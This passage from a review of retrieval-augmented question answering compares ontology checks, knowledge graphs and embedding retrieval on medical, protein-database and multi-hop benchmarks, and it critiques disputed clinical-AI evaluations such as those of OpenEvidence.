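| Model alone | 56.4% | 8.3% | 56.7% | 8.6% | 79.5% |
| Plain retrieval from medical texts | 61.0% | 5.3% | 61.3% | 5.3% | 81.0% |
| i-MedRAG (repeated search of medical texts) | 40.9% | 1.0% | 41.2% | 1.0% | 85.2% |
| One text search of the ontology | 68.7% | 18.2% | 69.1% | 20.1% | 81.8% |
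| Repeated text searches of the ontology | 69.2% | 31.5% | 65.3% | 32.9% | 83.1% |
| OA-RAG, first stage only | 63.6% | 9.2% | 63.9% | 9.4% | 84.7% |
| OA-RAG | 79.9% | 62.0% | 73.7% | 23.2% | 84.9% |

The scores of 62.0% and 5.3% on the open questions are not a fair comparison of ontologies with documents, because the questions came from the ontologies and the document retriever searched medical textbooks and a clinical reference work even when the question was about food. Repeated text searches of the same ontology are a better baseline, and they scored 31.5%. The remaining gap of about 30 points is good evidence that formal queries help, at least on questions like these, which translate almost directly into SELECT queries.

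OA-RAG lost its advantage when the facts were only in the text. On the open questions in the second test, it fell to 23.2%, below the 32.9% for repeated text searches. With the Gene Ontology, Qwen's exact queries found a correct concept for only 15 of 200 questions, compared with 106 in the first test, and the system gave no answer to 62.5% of the 200 questions. This matters for research questions because most scientific findings are in prose and nobody has written axioms for them.

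Retrieval was the bottleneck in both tests. OA-RAG retrieved all the evidence it needed for 61.7% of the multiple-choice questions but only 23.6% of the open ones, which have no answer options to suggest search terms. When it had the evidence, it cited that evidence in support of its answer at least 95% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 78% on open ones.

On the medical questions, the ontology added almost nothing. The full system scored 84.9%, while its first stage, which doesn't use the ontology, scored 84.7%. The model alone scored 79.5%, so the first stage accounts for nearly all of the improvement, probably because its prompt assigns an expert role and asks for step-by-step reasoning. Llama-3-8B gained slightly more from the later stages, rising from 61.9% to 62.8%. The later stages must have either made few corrections like the one in the liver case or turned nearly as many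 right answers into wrong ones. These questions also tested little formal reasoning, since 84% of Qwen's queries were DESCRIBE commands, which mainly look up a record.

The grounding levels were more useful. On the medical questions, Qwen was right 94.9% of the time when it chose "entailed" and 82.1% when it chose "supported". These two levels covered 39.7% of the questions, and accuracy on the rest was 72.1%. Some of the difference may be because easy questions are more likely to have a matching record. A user could reasonably check the answers outside these two levels first, though about one "entailed" answer in 20 was also wrong.

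Yang and colleagues emphasise that OA-RAG needs little computation. It used about 9,700 tokens and 5.8 model calls per medical question, compared with 96,700 tokens and 22 calls for i-MedRAG. Most of the difference arose because OA-RAG retrieved only about 1,000 tokens from the ontology, while i-MedRAG retrieved 63,600 from documents. When i-MedRAG was restricted to the same 8,192-token limit as OA-RAG, its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 66.7%, below that of the model alone. But the first stage of OA-RAG must need less computation than the whole system and is only 0.2 points less accurate, so it is the better choice for these questions.

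### Axioms as checks

Axioms can also reveal mistakes. Tawfiq and colleagues used their 5,038 pairs to check the functions that databases or prediction programs assign to whole genomes. For example, one kind of immune receptor activity necessarily includes binding to lipopolysaccharide (a molecule from bacterial cell walls). If a genome's list includes the activity but not the binding, something is missing. Curated lists for six model organisms largely passed this and similar checks, while the predictions of seven computational methods did not. A failed check doesn't show which entry is wrong, and the missing function may be one that nobody has recorded yet.

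The same idea can test a query that a language model has written. Most of the checks use three kinds of axiom. A domain axiom gives the class of things that can have a relation, and a range axiom gives the class of things that the relation can point to. A disjointness axiom says that two classes have no members in common. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) illustrates the checks with a small invented ontology in which only people have birth dates and birthplaces, a birthplace must be a place, and no person is a city.

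| Question | What the query asks for | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Caught: Dublin is a city, so it can't have a birth date |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | False alarm: the query is right, but the ontology doesn't define "population" |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Missed: people can be born in a place, so the query passes |

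Checks like these drop the open-world assumption. Suppose a database records Marie Curie as a chemist and gives her birth date, but no axiom makes every chemist a person. A reasoner would use the domain axiom for birth dates to infer that Curie was a person, whereas a checker would flag the query because the database does not already list her as one. A checker that followed OWL's own rules would catch little, because a domain axiom rules nothing out until another axiom contradicts the inference. Without the assumption, however, any gap in the ontology or the data can cause a false alarm.

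### The curated ontology against real answers

Orzechowski and colleagues measured how often this happens on UniProt, a large protein database with an ontology written by its curators. Seven language models answered 210 generated questions three times each by writing SPARQL queries and running them. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that the program could check, and about 15.5% of those were wrong.

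The curated ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the correct ones. In a typical batch of 1,000 answers, it would flag 29 wrong answers and 142 correct ones. Only 17.1% of the flagged answers were wrong, barely more than the 15.5% expected from flagging answers at random.

Two annotators examined a sample of the false alarms. Most happened because the query used a term that the ontology didn't define, and most of the others came from the closed-world reading of the axioms. UniProt's ontology also contradicts UniProt's data in places. For example, it defines the values of the property "maximum" as decimal numbers, but all 139 values in UniProt are whole numbers. The disjointness axioms, the ones that can prove a real contradiction, caught nothing the other checks had missed.

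An ontology that fits the data better should raise fewer false alarms, so Orzechowski and colleagues built several. They derived one from the database by listing which classes and relations occur together at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote others from a summary of the same data, for less than a dollar each. The table compares the curated and data-derived ontologies with two checks that need no ontology. One flags any query that returns nothing. The other, called the LLM judge, has the model that wrote the answer review it along with the question, the query and the results. The last column counts the answers that changed when the model retried once after a flag.

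| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that were right | Wrong answers fixed / correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% | 2 / 0 |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 28 / 5 |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% | 3 / 1 |
| LLM judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% | 40 / 83 |

The data-derived ontology raised far fewer false alarms, partly because it can't flag any pattern that is common in the data, but it missed more than nine in ten wrong answers. The ontologies that Claude wrote varied widely. Two flagged 7% and 9% of the wrong answers, while another flagged 43% along with 24% of the correct ones. To prevent Claude from relying on its memory of UniProt, Orzechowski and colleagues also had it write three ontologies from a summary with the names disguised. These flagged 5.0% of the wrong answers and 1.8% of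 the correct ones.

In a further test on 9,753 queries with deliberate faults, the curated ontology caught 60.1% of the faults, compared with 18.9% of the models' real errors. But 79.2% of the faulty queries returned nothing, so looking for empty results caught more of them than any single ontology did. Queries with real errors nearly always returned something plausible. A checker tested only on deliberate faults will therefore look much better than it is.

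The curated ontology was less accurate than the LLM judge, but retrying answers helped more when the ontology had flagged them. When the ontology wrongly flagged a correct answer, models changed it to a wrong one only about 1% of the time. After flags from the judge, they made 83 correct answers wrong and corrected 40 wrong ones. This may be because a model's own written objection is more persuasive than a message about a class mismatch.

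Even with the curated ontology, the benefit was small. One retry changed each model's accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.0 points, and a retry after a flag used a median of about 66,000 tokens. The axioms may not have caused the gain. When the program sent "Please re-check your answer" instead of the specific message, models still fixed 20.2% of the flagged wrong answers, compared with 28.3% with the specific message, and changed 0.2% of the correct ones to wrong answers, compared with 1.0%. The overall difference in accuracy between the two messages was indistinguishable from zero. Orzechowski and colleagues did not report a test that retried a random selection of answers, which would have shown whether the flags themselves helped.

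Putting the ontology in the prompt before the model writes its query helped some models much more than others. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy rose from 15.7% with no ontology to 44.4% with the curated one and 52.7% with the data-derived one, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed between 95% and 96% in all three cases. Across the seven models, accuracy was 2.1 points higher with the data-derived ontology than with the curated one.

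### A valid query for the wrong question

A better ontology would not have caught most of the real errors. Annotators examined 64 wrong answers that every check had missed, and agreed on the kind of error in 41. Of these, 21 had a query that followed the wrong path through the graph, and 13 had a query with the wrong filter or scope. They judged that almost none of the missed errors could be detected from the structure of the query, even with a correct ontology.

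A structural check examines the query, the ontology and the data, but not the user's question. Suppose a query finds the PHBV sample with the highest melting point. The query is right if the user asked for the highest and wrong if they asked for the lowest, but the check must give the same result in both cases because its inputs are the same. It therefore either misses the error when the user asked for the lowest or raises a false alarm when they asked for the highest.

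The artificial faults included 245 of this type, such as queries that swapped a minimum for a maximum or counted repeated items once instead of every time. The curated ontology, the data-derived one and the three that Claude wrote from disguised names caught none of them. The LLM judge caught all 41 that it reviewed, because it could compare the query with the question. Catching such errors therefore requires a judge, either a model or a person, although the retries show that acting on a model's objections can do more harm than good.

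### Why an earlier check reported large gains

The Ontology-based Query Check had produced much more encouraging results two years earlier. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, had GPT-4 write SPARQL queries about insurance data. Their program checked each query against six rules based on domains, ranges and defined terms, and two rules about the form of the output. If a query broke a rule, for example by having a policy sell an agent, the program sent GPT-4 an explanation and a request to rewrite the query. After three failed attempts, the system answered "unknown".

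They report that accuracy rose from 42.9% to 72.6%, with the remaining answers either "unknown" (8%) or wrong (19.4%). This 30-point rise probably overstates the benefit, because the starting figure counts only correct queries that passed the check the first time and leaves out any that the check flagged by mistake. In their earlier study, the same kind of prompt scored 54.2% without a check, which suggests a smaller but still substantial gain of about 18 points. Not all of the gain came from the ontology's logic, since 30% of the rule violations involved rules about output format, such as returning a readable name instead of an identifier. The company where both of them worked sells a product that includes the check.

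Orzechowski and colleagues ran the same rules on the UniProt answers. Together, the eight rules flagged 87.8% of the wrong answers and 90.2% of the correct ones. The two output rules were unsuitable, probably because identifiers are often the right answer to a question about proteins. The other six flagged 34.8% of the wrong answers and 22.1% of the correct ones. This is better than flagging at random, but more than three quarters of the flags were false alarms.

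The two settings differed in ways that favour the insurance test. Allemang and Sequeda used an ontology together with a mapping from the database to its terms, so the data and the ontology matched. GPT-4 also could not run its first query before the check, and it made many more errors than the newer models did on UniProt. When about half the queries are wrong, even the queries flagged by a mediocre check will often be wrong.

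A similar difference may explain the results for another checker. *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025) compares each query with a list of the relations in the data and sends any mismatches back to the model with suggested corrections. In tests on general and corporate data, removing this step lowered accuracy. On the UniProt answers, however, the checker flagged 5.5% of the wrong ones and 6.5% of the correct ones, slightly worse than chance. The models that wrote these answers could run their queries and repair obvious faults first, so probably few errors of the kind the checker detects were left. Smeros and colleagues say that the checker cannot guarantee that a query has the right meaning.

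Results on a set of harder questions, written by people, show how much the error rate and the ontology both matter. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered only 11.8% of these questions correctly on UniProt. The curated ontology flagged 34.3% of the wrong answers and 11.7% of the correct ones, and its flags were right 8.7 percentage points more often than random ones. On Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, Sonnet's accuracy was similar, at 11.9%. But Rhea's ontology has no domain, range or disjointness axioms and leaves out four relations that the data uses at least 15,000 times each. Its check flagged 41.8% of the wrong answers and 41.7% of the correct ones, so it was useless despite the high error rate.

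## How a model uses retrieved facts it already knows and facts it does not

A model's answer depends on both the retrieved evidence in its prompt and what it learned in training. For the PHBV question, a passage on propionate feeding might supply a fact that the model did not learn or repeat one that it did. A passage on the price of propionate is irrelevant and might make the answer worse. A passage with a misprint, in which propionate lowers the 3HV share, would contradict a fact that the model had learned correctly. Many studies report only the average effect over these cases, which helps explain why some find large gains from retrieval and others find none.

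### When the evidence contradicts a correct belief

For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with an excerpt that contains the answer. They asked six models each question without the excerpt, then with it, and then with versions in which they had changed the answer. One excerpt gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the excerpt and 30 mg with it. When the excerpt was changed to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when it was changed to 300 mg, the model answered 20 mg again.

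| Model | Followed a wrong excerpt when its own answer was right | Followed a right excerpt when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Both columns matter because a model that ignored every excerpt would score 0% in each, which is the best possible score in the first and the worst in the second. GPT-4o accepted corrections as readily as Claude Opus but accepted errors about twice as often. Models were less likely to accept a wrong value when it was further from the truth and when they had given their own answer a high probability. This tendency offers some protection against a tenfold dose error, but much less against a single misread digit.

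These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones also follow false evidence. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 general-knowledge questions, for example naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Many of the questions were obscure, and GPT-5.5 could answer only 62% of them unaided, so the false sentence often didn't conflict with a correct answer it already knew. But even on the questions it could answer, it gave the false answer 98.2% of the time when the prompt also restated its earlier answer.

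Models resisted more if they had given their own answer in an earlier turn of the conversation. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence 84.0% of the time, and 71.0% for the best-known subjects. Telling the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors had a much larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata did this on 100 of the questions, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, although DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time. However, every sentence in the test was false, so ignoring the document could only help. In a real system, the same instruction would also make the model discard correct evidence from the search.

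The tests differ too much to show that the newer models adopt false claims more readily than those in ClashEval. Wu and colleagues mostly changed numbers inside real excerpts, while Jeripity Venkata used single confident sentences with no surrounding text. A triple written out as a sentence looks much more like those single sentences. An extraction error in a graph may therefore pass into the answer more easily than the same error in a long passage, although neither study tested triples.

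Telling a model to rely on memory also works less well when it is shown a full, plausible passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and then showed it a passage. The model gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. The drop shows that the model failed to follow the instruction. It does not measure factual accuracy, because the questions had more than one acceptable answer and the researchers counted the model's original answer as the correct one.

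In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 medical questions and the clinical trials that answer them, and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models mostly reported the results as if the substitute, such as a bowling ball or mustard gas, had been the treatment. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the average increase in "uncertain" answers from the real trials to the altered ones was below 13 percentage points for every model.

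None of the nine is a current frontier model. The questions began "Given these studies", so reporting the studies' result was a faithful answer, but the models failed by rarely adding a warning. A system that answers from scientific papers is therefore likely to present a retracted or fraudulent paper's result as an ordinary finding unless the search removes the paper first.

### Passages that distract

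Embedding retrieval picks passages that resemble the question, and when those passages lack the answer, the resemblance makes them more distracting. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) grouped irrelevant passages by their similarity to the question and found that as similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer. The models seemed to treat the irrelevant passages as useful information.

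A few such passages may cause most of the loss in accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of Wikipedia passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, and found that the first 10% had a disproportionate effect across models and data sets. If this holds for scientific papers, removing half of the bad passages would recover much less than half of the lost accuracy. Training can reduce the loss. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), irrelevant documents lowered a model's factual scores by 30–40% relative to its scores without them, and training on examples with irrelevant documents cut the loss to 10%.

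*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found that only 22% of the top 16 passages retrieved for medical queries were relevant, and that nearly a third of queries retrieved no relevant passage. Conventional retrieval made the models' answers less factual and less complete than they were without retrieval. An improved version beat conventional retrieval on exam questions for all nine models, but its advantage over no retrieval generally shrank as the score without retrieval rose.

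### A medical graph that added nothing

One explanation for the shrinking advantage is that strong models already know most of what a search returns. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested this in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, using MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and PrimeKG, the curated graph of diseases and drugs described earlier.

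They searched the graph in two ways. The simple search found nodes whose embeddings were close to the question's and collected their neighbours' triples. The other used an agent, always GPT-4.1, which linked names to nodes, wrote a Cypher query and tried up to twice more if the query failed or returned nothing. The same agent wrote the queries for all four answering models, so a model's score did not depend on how well it could write Cypher.

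They then repeated the agent test on a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms, which no model could have learned about in training.

| Answering model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, simple search | MedQA, agent | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
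| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

PrimeKG never changed a MedQA score by more than 3.4 points, or about five questions out of 150. With the invented facts, the same agent raised every model's accuracy from roughly chance to nearly 100%.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used only 150 to 200 questions per test, so they could have missed a real gain or loss of a few points on MedQA. A second full run gave differences of up to 5.5 points. In their eight-question pilot, the graph seemed to help a weak model by 25 points and hurt a strong one by 12.5, but this pattern disappeared when they used 200 questions.

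They conclude that PrimeKG's facts were redundant because the models had already learned them. That is plausible, but they did not check whether the models knew the fact needed to answer each question. Most of the agent's queries returned something, but a query can return true facts that are irrelevant to the answer.

The type of question on medical exams may be another reason retrieval helps little. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) also found no significant gain from retrieval in two 4-billion-parameter models. It suggests that such questions mostly require the model to combine a patient's symptoms and test results, so even a perfectly relevant passage may not help. Either explanation could account for the near-zero gain from OA-RAG's ontology on medical exams.

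Other results are mixed. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found small and inconsistent gains across ten biomedical data sets, although some of its measures count overlapping words, which is a poor guide to factual accuracy. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that searching textbooks can significantly improve MedQA scores. Its best set-up reworded the question before an embedding search and then reranked the results. A well-built search may still help at least some models answer exam questions.

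### Known and invented facts in one test

MedQA and the invented questions differ in difficulty and style, as well as in whether the models knew the facts. To remove the differences in difficulty and style, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru built a graph with 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease, plus 80 invented facts, and asked about both kinds in the same way. On the invented facts, the four models scored between 22.5% and 32.5% without the graph and 100% with it. On the textbook facts, they scored 100% either way.

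We can learn little from the second result, because the models had already reached 100% and could not improve. A better test would include facts that the models get right about half the time, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru list something similar as future work. A short program that looked up the answer in the graph without any language model also scored 100% on both kinds of fact. The questions were therefore simple lookups, and any system that found the right entry would have answered them.

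Another test used real facts that were too new for most of the models' training. The models had to choose which drug treats a given condition, using 13 drugs that the US regulator approved in 2026, with other recent drugs as the wrong options. They scored about 84% without the graph. Drug names often reveal the type of drug. For example, names ending in "-penem" belong to a family of antibiotics, so a model can match one to a urinary infection without having read about it.

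The name pivekimab sunirine gives no clue that the drug treats a rare blood cancer. When asked about that cancer, the models chose the drug in only one of 12 attempts, while the graph lookup got it right. But clues in names cannot explain every correct answer, because the models matched tividenofusp alfa to Hunter syndrome about 83% of the time, and its name has no obvious clue either. The models may have learned about some of these drugs in training, since researchers usually publish trials of a drug for years before its approval.

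The PHBV question has the same weakness when used to test retrieval, because a model with no information about bacterial feeds could get the correct answer, "valerate", from the name 3-hydroxyvalerate (3HV). The name would not help it answer how much a given dose of propionate raises the 3HV share.

### The same fact as text and as a graph

A smaller test in the same paper is the most relevant for comparing graphs with text. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru wrote 40 invented facts into ordinary prose and asked 80 questions about them. Accuracy was 20% without the prose and 100% when they put the relevant passage in the prompt. It was also 100% when a model instead extracted each fact into a graph and a program looked it up there.

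The gain therefore came from the new content, not from its form. If Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had run only the earlier tests, the rise from 22% to nearly 100% would have appeared to come from using graphs.

The graph's advantage was lower cost. With plain text, the system called a language model for all 80 questions. With the graph, it called one 40 times to extract the facts, then answered repeat questions about those facts without further calls. A laboratory would save money this way only if it repeated questions, for example by asking about the same few hundred measurements every day.

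The test leaves out the hardest part of retrieval, finding the right passage, because the researchers supplied it. The text method therefore could not miss the passage, bury it among distracting ones or find only half of a multi-hop answer. The graph method's task was also easy, because the prose was clean and no extraction program would confuse the invented names. The tie shows that models can use a simple fact equally well in either form, but not that both searches find it equally often. Both researchers work for Samyama, which makes the graph engine they used, so they had no obvious reason to favour plain text.

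### General-purpose models against clinical search tools

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru designed their study as a follow-up to a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper by Vishwanath and colleagues. It compared three general-purpose models with two products that doctors use to search medical literature, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

According to the paper's *Peer Review File*, the researchers used 500 MedQA questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Three language models graded the HealthBench answers by majority vote. The researchers also used 100 queries that clinicians had typed into a GPT system at the hospital network NYU Langone. Twelve physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

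The MedQA and HealthBench scores below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, except GPT-5.2's MedQA score, which Mandarapu and Kunkunuru quote.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
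| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The study did not test whether retrieval makes answers worse, because the general-purpose models also had search tools switched on. The clinical tools differed from them in the underlying model, hidden instructions, answer layout and much else.

The gap on real queries may also have little to do with factual accuracy. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers attributed its weakness to communication rather than knowledge. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries, which probably lowered its completeness score. The systems did not differ significantly in how often physicians flagged harmful content or hallucinations (statements they judged to be made up). Physicians often disagreed on the exact score for an answer, but all 12 ranked the general-purpose models higher overall.

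Both companies objected. Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. The company alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had refused their request for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests. UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the sample of real queries, and the researchers had indeed published only some of them.

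OpenEvidence also argued that the general-purpose models had probably seen the public test questions in training, and that HealthBench rewards style. Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering* that the company showed an example in which it had lost 20% for leaving out a particular email header. The journal's reviewers had raised similar doubts about the public tests, and the researchers responded by adding the real queries. Those queries had never been public, so prior exposure cannot explain the gap on them. Kucharski also points out that OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam.

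### Which HealthBench score

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru raised a separate doubt about the 88.0% for GPT-5.2. HealthBench comes in several versions. The full set has many criteria for each answer, some of which subtract points. The Consensus version has a few criteria on which physicians largely agreed, and none subtracts points. In both, the score is

points earned ÷ total points available for good behaviour

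with negative scores raised to 0. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru measured 46.5% for GPT-5.2 on the full set and 90.9% on Consensus, with a 95% confidence interval of 87.4% to 94.4%. The published 88.0% fits the second figure and is far from the first.

They also argue that no model could reach 88% on the full set, because HealthBench's ideal answers scored only about 47% on it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.2 beat the ideal answers on Consensus, where they scored about 82%, so they are not an upper limit. The close match with the Consensus score is better evidence. The choice of version does not change the ranking if every system was tested on the same one, but the 88.0% is not comparable with scores from the full set.

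When the researchers repeated the MedQA test, GPT-5.2 also scored differently, at 90.0% instead of 94.2%, with or without web search. They attribute the difference to changes in the model over four months. The new score is almost the same as OpenEvidence's published 89.6%, although they could not rerun OpenEvidence for a fair comparison.

### The opposite result

Later the same month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that OpenEvidence was best. They showed 149 physicians pairs of answers to 620 real queries in the physicians' own specialties, without naming the systems. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. The same difference was −1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. The general-purpose models again had web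 search.

This study also has problems. OpenEvidence supplied the queries and ran the survey, although the researchers were not affiliated with it and agreed on the plan in advance. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Answer length also affected the accuracy ratings. Every system won more comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

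One team took its real queries from a GPT system at NYU Langone and the other from OpenEvidence, so each set came from one side of the comparison. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may ask the two kinds of system different things. If so, each result could be correct for the users of that platform, and neither would settle whether retrieval makes answers more accurate.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems in Chinese. Each system answered at least 311 of 319 questions about clinical guidelines correctly. But when given a patient's real laboratory report and no stated problem, the systems earned only 18% to 45% of the available points. They lost some points because certain criteria required a named source, which the prompt had not requested. They also did poorly at applying the evidence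 to the patient, earning an average of 37% of the points for that skill.

A model can therefore know a guideline and still fail to use it, so retrieving facts it already knows may not be redundant. Putting the right guideline in the prompt might lead the model to apply it. OpenEvidence, which searches the literature, earned 70% of the points for applying evidence, the most of any system. But Zhao and colleagues did not test the general-purpose models with and without retrieval, and OpenEvidence ranked only seventh on simpler cases that stated the clinical question.

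## Which method wins on which kind of question when both search the same text

Some studies build the graph from the same documents that the embedding index holds. One is *RAG vs. GraphRAG* by Han, Ma and colleagues, published at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026.

The researchers cut every document into passages of about 256 tokens, used one embedding model throughout, and let each method retrieve its ten best results. They built the graphs with GPT-4o-mini. They saved each method's results and had Llama 3.1 answer from them, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The amount of evidence still differed, because one graph result can bring in much more text than one passage.

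### Single facts and chains of facts

Natural Questions consists of real Google searches that a single passage can usually answer. HotpotQA questions require at least two passages. MultiHop-RAG has 2,556 questions about news articles. Its inference questions ask for something that several articles describe, its comparison questions ask whether articles agree, and its temporal questions ask about the order or timing of events. About 12% of its questions have no answer in the articles, so the model should decline to answer them.

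For the first two sets, the score is F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference. If the reference is "propionate" and the answer is "sodium propionate", half the answer's words are right (a precision of 1/2) and no reference word is missing (a recall of 1). F1 is then 2 × 1/2 × 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 0.67, or 67 on the scale below. The MultiHop-RAG columns give the percentage of correct answers. All results are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

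| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | No answer | All MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| RAPTOR (a tree of summaries, no triples) | 60.0 | 61.3 | 91.9 | 55.3 | 45.3 | 90.0 | 68.8 |
| Triples alone | 34.3 | 25.0 | 55.8 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 98.7 | 41.2 |
| Triples with their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 67.4 | 34.7 | 17.2 | 97.3 | 48.5 |
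| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 | 69.0 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 | 64.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 91.5 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 | 70.3 |

In Han and colleagues' results, the advantage of graphs on multi-hop questions comes mainly from temporal questions. They conclude more broadly that embedding retrieval suits single facts and graphs suit multi-hop questions. HippoRAG 2, which uses a graph to rank the original passages, gave 83 more correct answers on MultiHop-RAG than embedding retrieval did. It gained 112 on temporal questions and 7 on comparisons, but lost 5 on inference questions and 31 on questions with no answer. Inference questions also draw on several articles, and embedding retrieval got 92% of them right. On the multi-hop part of NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, the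 two methods were almost equal, at 47.3% for embedding retrieval and 47.8% for HippoRAG 2.

### Questions the text cannot answer

Global search got only 19.3% of the unanswerable questions right, so the model answered about four in five of them. This method gives the model summaries of large clusters, which nearly always contain something on the topic.

The methods' ranking on temporal questions was almost exactly reversed on unanswerable ones. Many temporal questions are yes-or-no questions, so a model that always guessed could get about half of those right. Embedding retrieval's score of 30.7% on temporal questions suggests that the model often abstained when it should have answered. More related material in the prompt seems to make the model more likely to answer, which helps when the material contains the answer but otherwise leads to answers where the model should have abstained.

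The best method therefore depends on what share of questions the collection cannot answer. Given the scores above, embedding retrieval would overtake local graph search if more than about 22% of questions were unanswerable, and would overtake HippoRAG 2 if more than about a third were. Researchers often ask about things that nobody has measured, so their share of unanswerable questions could easily be higher than the 12% in this test.

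### Longer prompts and better graphs

Local graph search put about 9,770 tokens of evidence in the prompt, while the ten passages from embedding retrieval came to 3,631. Han and colleagues raised the number of passages to match the graph search's token count, so that they could separate the effect of the graph from that of the extra text. They also rebuilt the graph with GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. These results are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

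| Method | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | No answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval, ten passages | 94.9% | 56.3% | 25.7% | 91.4% | 65.8% |
| Embedding retrieval, same length as the graph's evidence | 96.0% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 88.7% | 71.0% |
| Local search, graph by GPT-4o-mini | 92.0% | 60.2% | 49.1% | 88.7% | 71.2% |
| Local search, graph by GPT-4o | 93.6% | 66.6% | 58.5% | 81.1% | 75.1% |

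With prompts of equal length, the graph's overall lead shrank from 5.4 points to 0.2, or about four questions. The temporal gap fell from 23 points to 5, so most of the graph's apparent advantage on temporal questions came from the longer prompt. Han and colleagues reasonably take the remaining 5-point gap as a sign that the graph helps beyond adding text, but that gap is only about 31 questions.

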